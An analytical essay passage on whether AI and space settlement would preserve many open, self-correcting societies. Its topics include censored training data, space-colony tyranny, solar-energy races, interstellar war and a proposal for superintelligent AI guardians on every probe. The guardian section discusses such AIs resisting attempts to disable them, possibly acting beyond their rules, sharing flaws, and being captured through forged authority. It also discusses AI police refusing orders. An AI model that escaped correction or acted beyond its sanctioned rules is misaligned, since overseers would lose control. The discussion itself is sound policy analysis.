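But rulers can shape what models learn. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts (2021) trained language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese edition of Wikipedia. The software trained on Baidu Baike placed "democracy" closer to negative words such as "chaos". Outsiders can sometimes undo this kind of influence. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 to answer questions it had avoided, and released the new version for anyone to download.

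AI might help dissidents organise as well as inform themselves. The closest good evidence comes from an older technology, the Russian social network VK. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) studied its spread before the protests of 2011, using the home towns of its earliest student users to separate its effect from other differences between cities. A 10 per cent increase in the number of users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 per cent and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

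VK's founder later lost control of the company to owners friendly to the Kremlin, and Russian courts have since jailed people for what they posted there. An AI assistant controlled by similar owners would be even more dangerous, because dissidents might tell it their plans. They would be safer with a model that runs on their own machines.

AI has already helped some critics hide their identities. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, when the government was arresting journalists, a group of news organisations used two AI-generated presenters, El Pana and La Chama, so that no reporter had to appear on screen. Exiles could use similar tools to broadcast home without endangering their relatives. But secret police can also use AI to identify a writer by her style, or to monitor exiles in languages that few officers speak.

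The methods that could preserve a dictatorship could also protect an open society from closing. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, AI police and soldiers could refuse to help a president who cancelled an election, but obey whoever won the next one. Popper wanted such a rule, though he left open who would enforce it. People would also have to be able to correct the AI itself, since its makers might have misunderstood the constitution.

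AI could also make it cheaper for small states to defend themselves. Ukraine had almost no navy when Russia invaded in 2022, yet it used missiles and small unmanned boats to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea. People steered most of the boats by remote control. With better AI, a small country would need fewer trained operators, and an enemy could not stop its drones by jamming their signals. Attackers can use drones too, so the advantage may not last.

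If the advantage lasted, it would protect closed states as well as open ones. Cheap drones might have helped Norway resist the German invasion of 1940, but they might equally have helped the Khmer Rouge stay in power in Cambodia, where its government was responsible for well over a million deaths before Vietnam invaded and removed it in 1979.

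## Would settling space preserve many independent societies?

Some people hope that free societies could protect themselves by moving into space, because an enemy can copy or outnumber a small country's drones but cannot remove the distance between worlds. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Forethought quotes, wrote that outer space offers "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics". If any group that disliked its government could found a society on another world, its members could leave without finding a country willing to admit them as refugees. The survival claim would also rest on far more than two hundred states.

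80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also argues that settlements able to live without supplies from Earth could survive a disaster there and help humanity recover. The first colonies would not be self-sufficient. Mars has an atmosphere about 1 per cent as dense as Earth's and soil that is toxic to people, so a base there would long depend on Earth for parts, fuel and new colonists. Until that changed, whoever sent the ships could overrule the colony by withholding them.

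### Who controls the air?

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell thinks the need to manufacture air in a space colony would help tyrants. In *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* (2009), he argued that lethal surroundings push people towards collective control of politics and the economy, most clearly in the production of oxygen. If one plant supplied a colony of five thousand people, its managers would hardly need police, because they could threaten to cut off the oxygen. They could also truthfully say that a strike at the plant would endanger everyone's life.

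In an earlier article, *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty*, he predicted that colonists would need so many laws to protect their freedom that the laws themselves might become a form of despotism. His *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* adds that great distances would encourage colonies to isolate themselves and do without trade. This isolation would also remove much of the outside contact that the restoration claim depends on.

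Cockell does not think tyranny is inevitable. In a piece for Zeringue (2022) about his book *Interplanetary Liberty*, he advised founders to assume it will emerge and build in checks from the start. Some checks would be physical. Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space* describes his advice to avoid relying on a single oxygen plant, which a despot could exploit. Several plants under separate owners would provide the kind of redundancy Landau recommended for governments, as long as the plants did not all share one power supply.

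In *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain*, Waller applies Hirschman's theory and expects authoritarian rule to be the norm in space colonies. Colonists could not leave, and anyone who complained might seem to endanger the whole colony by dividing it. Most colonies would also begin as missions under a commander or a company's executives, neither of whom answers to voters. Waller compares these colonies with the British and Dutch East India companies, which ruled territory under charters from distant governments.

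But company rule does not always last. The Virginia Company imposed martial law on its colony at Jamestown, but in 1619 it let colonists elect an assembly, partly to attract more settlers. The first captive Africans arrived in Virginia the same year, and they could neither vote nor leave.

In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford (2022) reports a similar argument from the space advocate Robert Zubrin, who thinks that people will not freely emigrate to a tyranny. Founders who need settlers have a reason to offer them liberty, but that reason weakens once the settlers have arrived and cannot afford the journey back. The settlers' children will have had no choice about living there.

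### War and federation between planets

Daniel Deudney, a scholar of international relations, thinks that colonies would endanger Earth as well as their own inhabitants. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, identifies four main worries in Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020):

- Weapons in space will make nuclear war on Earth more likely.
- The effort to build and maintain space infrastructure will push the world towards a single authoritarian state.
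- States will turn the technology for steering asteroids into a weapon.
- A colony on Mars will eventually fight a war with Earth that threatens civilisation.

Deudney also thinks that colonies would change any world government. Without them, a government of the whole Earth would have no foreign enemies and little need for a large army. If a colony on Mars could attack it, the government would have the usual reasons to put security before freedom. He therefore wants to postpone ambitious expansion into space for at least several centuries.

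Milligan is less sure that anyone can predict so much. He points out that a state could use much the same technology to steer an asteroid away from Earth as towards it, so the danger might peak and then decline. He also sees no political way to get countries to give up their plans. These are good reasons to doubt that catastrophe is inevitable, but a defence against asteroids would have to work every time.

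Crawford, a planetary scientist, agrees with Deudney that unregulated expansion would be dangerous, but proposes a federation instead of a delay. Countries would first form a federal world government, which they need anyway to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change. New colonies would join it when they were founded, as western territories joined the United States. The federation would guarantee the colonists' rights and leave local matters to them. Since Mars would be a member, not a foreign power, Earth would have less reason to arm against it.

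Crawford denies that the solar system is too big for a federation. A message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas in 1787 a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. But a federation sometimes has to send troops as well as messages, as the United States did to Mississippi in 1962. With present rockets, the journey to Mars takes about seven months, and good launch opportunities come only about every 26 months.

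Crawford also notes that none of the 37 states that joined the original thirteen became totalitarian. That is a low standard, since Mississippi, one of the 37, disenfranchised its Black citizens despite the constitution's guarantee of a republican form of government. A federation of planets might do better if it acted sooner, but its central government could also lose the ability to correct itself.

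### Could one power capture the Sun's energy?

Colonies might also lose their independence if one country controlled the energy they needed. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, of which less than a billionth reaches Earth. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. A country that collected a thousandth of the Sun's output would therefore have about 19 billion times as much power as everyone uses today.

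Davidson, who asked whether one country could outgrow the others on Earth, considered two ways space could matter. In his essay for Forethought, he first imagines a country that already produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. If it stayed on Earth, technology would eventually reach its limits and other countries would catch up. But if it took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it was still ahead, it could stay dominant even after the others had matched its technology.

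This would lock in an existing lead without increasing it. To extend its lead through space, a country would need a winner-takes-all advantage that let it turn, say, 60 per cent of world output into more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Davidson thinks such an advantage is plausible but does not try to resolve the question.

Jordan Stone, a researcher on the governance of space, has modelled how robots might mine an asteroid and turn the material into thin solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The collectors would power more mining, which would supply material for more collectors. Stone adapted the model from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who calculated that self-replicating machines could take the planet Mercury apart in about 31 years. By Stone's account, the machines would mine 99 per cent of the material in the last four of those years. He guesses that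 a version using asteroids would take between 20 and 60 years.

Catching up would be very expensive for a late starter. In Stone's example, someone starts the process with $500 million. After four years their collecting area has grown 80-fold, so a rival would have to begin with $40 billion to match it. After five years it has grown 150-fold, and the rival would need $75 billion. The rival might not be able to build and launch that much equipment at any price.

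The size of the advantage depends heavily on how fast the machines can copy themselves. Suppose two powers invest the same amount, one a year after the other, and their machines double at the same steady rate until they run out of material. The table shows what share of the total the first power would own, and how long a million tonnes of machinery would take to grow to the mass of Mercury.

| Time to double | First mover's share | Time to reach the mass of Mercury |
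|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 53% | 241 years |
| 1 year | 67% | 48 years |
| 6 months | 80% | 24 years |
| 1 month | 99.98% | 4 years |

Stone's 80-fold growth in four years implies a doubling time of seven to eight months. At that rate, a one-year lead would give the leader about three quarters of the total, and a three-year lead about 96 per cent.

Stone thinks a company that had started building solar collectors might pass as an ordinary mining business for a while, since collectors a few millimetres thick would be almost invisible edge-on. He puts the chance that this could work at only about 20 per cent. A late starter could also fight back by building closer to the Sun and shading the earlier collectors. The competitors would then move further and further inwards until their equipment could not get rid of the heat. Sharing the sunlight among several powers might therefore be unstable without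 agreed rules.

When Stone presented the model, one researcher questioned his range of 20 to 60 years, and Stone conceded that it was only his own informed guess. Another argued that powers able to build such machines would all know how much they could lose by waiting a year, so none would wait that long. They could also use the machines to expand industry on Earth, and Davidson suspects that this growth might decide the contest before anyone reached the asteroids. A sceptic doubted that the work could be kept secret, because most of the necessary technology does not exist and developing it would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme.

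The objection about waiting is strong if several countries acquire the machines at about the same time. It is much weaker if one country reaches advanced AI first and keeps it secret, because its lead on Earth would then become a lead in space. Stone guesses that events on Earth will account for about 70 per cent of what determines who controls the long-term future, and competition for the Sun's energy for most of the rest.

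### What does space law forbid?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main international law on the subject, forbids countries from claiming any part of space as territory, whether by declaring sovereignty, by use or occupation, or in any other way. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Private companies must comply too, because the treaty requires each state to authorise and supervise what its companies do.

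The treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, limit how much sunlight anyone may collect, or specify whether a company owns the metal it mines from an asteroid. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States passed a law in 2015 that recognises such ownership for its citizens and companies, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have also passed laws on space resources. The Moon Agreement of 1979 proposed stricter international rules, but the biggest space powers did not join it.

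A rival could argue that a company whose collectors filled the best orbits had appropriated them by use. The treaty has no court to decide the question, and any member can withdraw on a year's notice. By Stone's figures, a leader's collecting area might triple in that year. Countries that want several powers to share the Sun's energy would have to agree on limits before anyone knows who would gain from breaking them.

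### Too far away to govern

Beyond the solar system, even messages become slow. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires could hold together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message travelling at the speed of light would take 4.2 years to get from the Sun to the nearest star, Proxima Centauri.

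A human ruler on Earth could hardly run a colony 4.2 light-years away. If the colony's governor cancelled an election, Earth would hear about it 4.2 years later. Ships sent at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to arrive, and by then most of the people who had expected to vote would be old or dead. The ships' commander would also be acting on orders from a government that might itself have changed several times.

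The communication delay between star systems would not protect a colony from a ruler who travelled with it. If copies of the same AI governed every system, each could carry out the same policy without asking for instructions. The colonies would then not be independent, despite the distance between them, and a fault in the AI could leave all of them unable to correct themselves.

### How would star systems fight?

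A colony that can govern itself may still be easy to conquer. Millidge examined the most favourable realistic case for an attacker fighting across intergalactic space by imagining a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, in which each side can use much of its galaxy's energy. He assumed that nobody can travel faster than light, and considered three kinds of weapon.

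The attacker could fire lasers. At 10^35 watts, about a hundredth of a large galaxy's light, they would deliver enough energy to tear the Earth apart in roughly two thousandths of a second. The defender would get no warning, because no signal could arrive before the light. But the attacker would be aiming at an image 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Astronomers can predict where a star will be after five million years, but a space habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

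The attacker could also launch projectiles at close to the speed of light, which would need no explosives. Unlike a beam, a projectile can carry sensors and correct its course as it approaches. But at 90 per cent of the speed of light it would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. A defender who saw it coming could make it miss with a slight push, without having to destroy it. Space is so empty that the projectile would probably never hit anything else.

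An invasion fleet has the worst prospects. It must carry fuel to slow down before landing, and its exhaust would point towards the defenders for thousands of years. The defenders would have factories nearby, while the fleet's own supplies would be millions of light years away.

Millidge concluded that a prepared defender could hold out using far fewer resources than its attacker. The defender would have to live in billions of small, moving habitats, keep spare factories hidden, and watch the edges of the galaxy for intruders. An attacker that only wanted resources would then lose more than it gained. A civilisation would be much easier to destroy if it had only just arrived, or if most of its people lived on planets or around fixed stars.

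*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, accepts that defence probably wins but disputes much of the physics. It is right that Millidge underestimated how much a laser beam spreads. For a transmitter of width *D*, light of wavelength *λ* and a distance *L*, the smallest spot that the beam can make has a radius of about

*r* = 1.22 *λL*/*D*

To focus visible light from Andromeda on a spot 1,000 kilometres across, the transmitter would have to be about 30 million kilometres wide, a fifth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge suggested thousands of kilometres. The critique's figure, at least 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, is much too large. A civilisation that had surrounded its stars with collectors might still be able to build a transmitter 30 million kilometres wide, but attack would be harder than Millidge's figure implies.

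The critique also argues that deflecting a projectile would take more than a nudge, estimating that pushing a million-tonne projectile aside in its last hour would require about 10^20 joules. But the projectile would carry about a million times that much energy, so the defender would still have the advantage.

A more serious objection is that Millidge assumes the two sides are equally strong. An attacker with a thousand times the defender's resources could waste most of them and still have more than the defender. Unknown physics might also favour attack, for instance by making projectiles undetectable. Another essay, *colder war*, concludes nearly the opposite, that deterrence would fail in space and pre-emptive strikes would be almost certain.

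Distance helps to reconcile the two views. Millidge himself thought that attack and defence would be more evenly matched between neighbouring stars. Within the solar system, light travels between planets in minutes, there are few targets, and a hole in a dome can kill everyone under it. The first colonies would therefore be where defence is weakest. Interstellar distances could later protect whoever won the contest for the solar system.

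### A closed society that nobody can reach

The distances that protected an open society from conquest would also make it hard to rescue people from a closed one. Nobody could occupy a distant star system as the Allies occupied Germany, cut off its supplies, or offer it membership of a rich neighbouring market. Stone guesses that an attacker from another star would have to spend between five and twenty times as much as the defender. At five to one, six star systems, each as rich as the tyranny, would have to commit more than four fifths of their combined resources to defeat it. Few societies would make that sacrifice for strangers, and they could not know whether the tyranny would still exist when their forces arrived.

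Outsiders at another star could still broadcast news, science, arguments and instructions for building things. The rulers could not stop the broadcasts, but they could control the receivers. In a colony where people cannot go outdoors without equipment, a government might find it easier to monopolise radio telescopes than East Germany found it to stop people from watching western television. Closed societies could broadcast too, so the messages might not be good ones.

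Example is the other form of influence that can cross space without permission. People who could see a flourishing neighbour clearly, and believed what they saw, would learn that another way of life was possible. Their rulers might also learn from it for their own reasons, as China's did from richer economies after 1978. But the rulers would face little pressure to do so if no neighbour could threaten them.

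Migration could be slow and expensive, but it may still be possible. Digital people, if they ever exist, might travel as data at the speed of light. Biological people would need a ship, the rulers' consent or a way to leave without it, and a society prepared to receive them decades later. Even then, migration might rescue people without restoring the ability of the society they left to correct itself.

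With so little chance of reopening, the number of societies matters less than it seems. Suppose there are 100 billion open star systems, roughly one for each star in the galaxy by a low estimate, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance per century of closing for good. After about 11,000 years, only one would still be open on average. In that time, a message travelling at the speed of light could cross about a ninth of the galaxy.

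Open societies could postpone this by founding new ones faster than the old ones closed, but only until they ran out of places to settle. In the long run, their risk of closing would have to fall towards zero. AI systems that faithfully enforced an open constitution might achieve that, but the same technology could also make closed societies permanent.

### Who gets the stars first?

MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay on lasting influence that if conquest between stars is nearly impossible, the first owners of star systems may keep them indefinitely. They might later sell or give some away, but the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on the original one.

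He considers several ways to distribute them. If whoever arrives first becomes the owner, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins will stay strong. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. People could instead agree on a principle of fairness, but then a mistake in the principle might become permanent.

The decision could come soon after AI and robots begin to transform the economy. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. A power that controlled the Sun's energy could therefore quickly claim an enormous number of worlds.

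Settling many worlds would not necessarily create many independent societies. If one government sent all the spacecraft, with the same AI and the same laws, a galaxy full of settlements might have no more variety than a single country. Giving star systems to many different groups would provide a better safeguard. Some systems could also be reserved for people who later wanted to leave their societies, though somebody would have to stop others from taking those systems first.

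### An AI guardian on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes such an enforcer. It accepts that a distant capital could not punish crimes in time, and recommends that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to prevent them on the spot. The name comes from Nozick's minimal state, a kind of state that critics had called a nightwatchman. The AI would remain more powerful than anyone in the new colony, but would enforce only a short universal code and otherwise let people govern themselves.

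The code would address three kinds of harm that a colony could do even if nobody could conquer its neighbours:

- It might burn up resources in a race to claim as much of space as possible, which would favour values like those of Carlsmith's locusts.
- It might destroy everyone else, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light.
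- It might create suffering on an astronomical scale, perhaps among digital minds.

Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a civilisation with the best possible technology could trigger it. If it is possible, having many societies is itself a danger. If each of a billion star systems had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, about a thousand would be expected to do so, and one would be enough. This is the same problem as Bostrom's black ball, except that there would be no world police to prevent it.

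To prevent these harms, a guardian would inspect large factories and computers, watch for attempts to disable it, and stop any fast spacecraft from leaving without its own guardian. It might also enforce contracts between star systems and collect taxes. Legitimate authorities could send it new rules, for instance after a vote. But a vote across the galaxy would take more than a hundred thousand years to organise, and anyone who could forge the result could control every guardian.

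Forethought acknowledges that the proposal would deliberately lock in a code before anyone knew what later generations might learn. It also warns that a code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral and social progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to change might let dangerous people evade or rewrite it. Forethought would therefore delay departures until people had thought carefully about the rules, and would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that a guardian could not act beyond those rules.

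It also warns that identical guardians could share a flaw. Using different designs would make it less likely that every guardian is flawed, but more likely that some are. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every guardian is flawed. With ten designs, that chance is almost zero, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to about 10 per cent. Ten designs are much safer if a flawed guardian would become a local tyrant, but one design is safer if a flawed guardian would let a single colony destroy the universe.

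The narrow code would also do little to support the restoration claim. A government could censor its people, forbid them to leave and rule for ever without breaking any of the three prohibitions. A guardian could also enforce a right to emigrate, much as Nozick wanted his central authority to do. That would help people trapped in a closed colony, but the guardian would have to decide who was really free to go and who had to receive them. Each added duty would make its power harder to limit.

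The proposal makes most sense if one colony could destroy all the others, because then no number of independent societies would be safe without common enforcement. If physics rules that out, the proposal would put every society under an authority it could not remove, in order to prevent harms that are mostly local. People could learn much more about whether physics allows such an attack before launching the first probe.

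Forethought suggests that the guardians might eventually switch themselves off. The expansion of the universe will carry distant galaxies so far apart that nothing done in one can affect another. A disaster in one galaxy could then not spread to the rest, and nobody outside would know if a society there closed.
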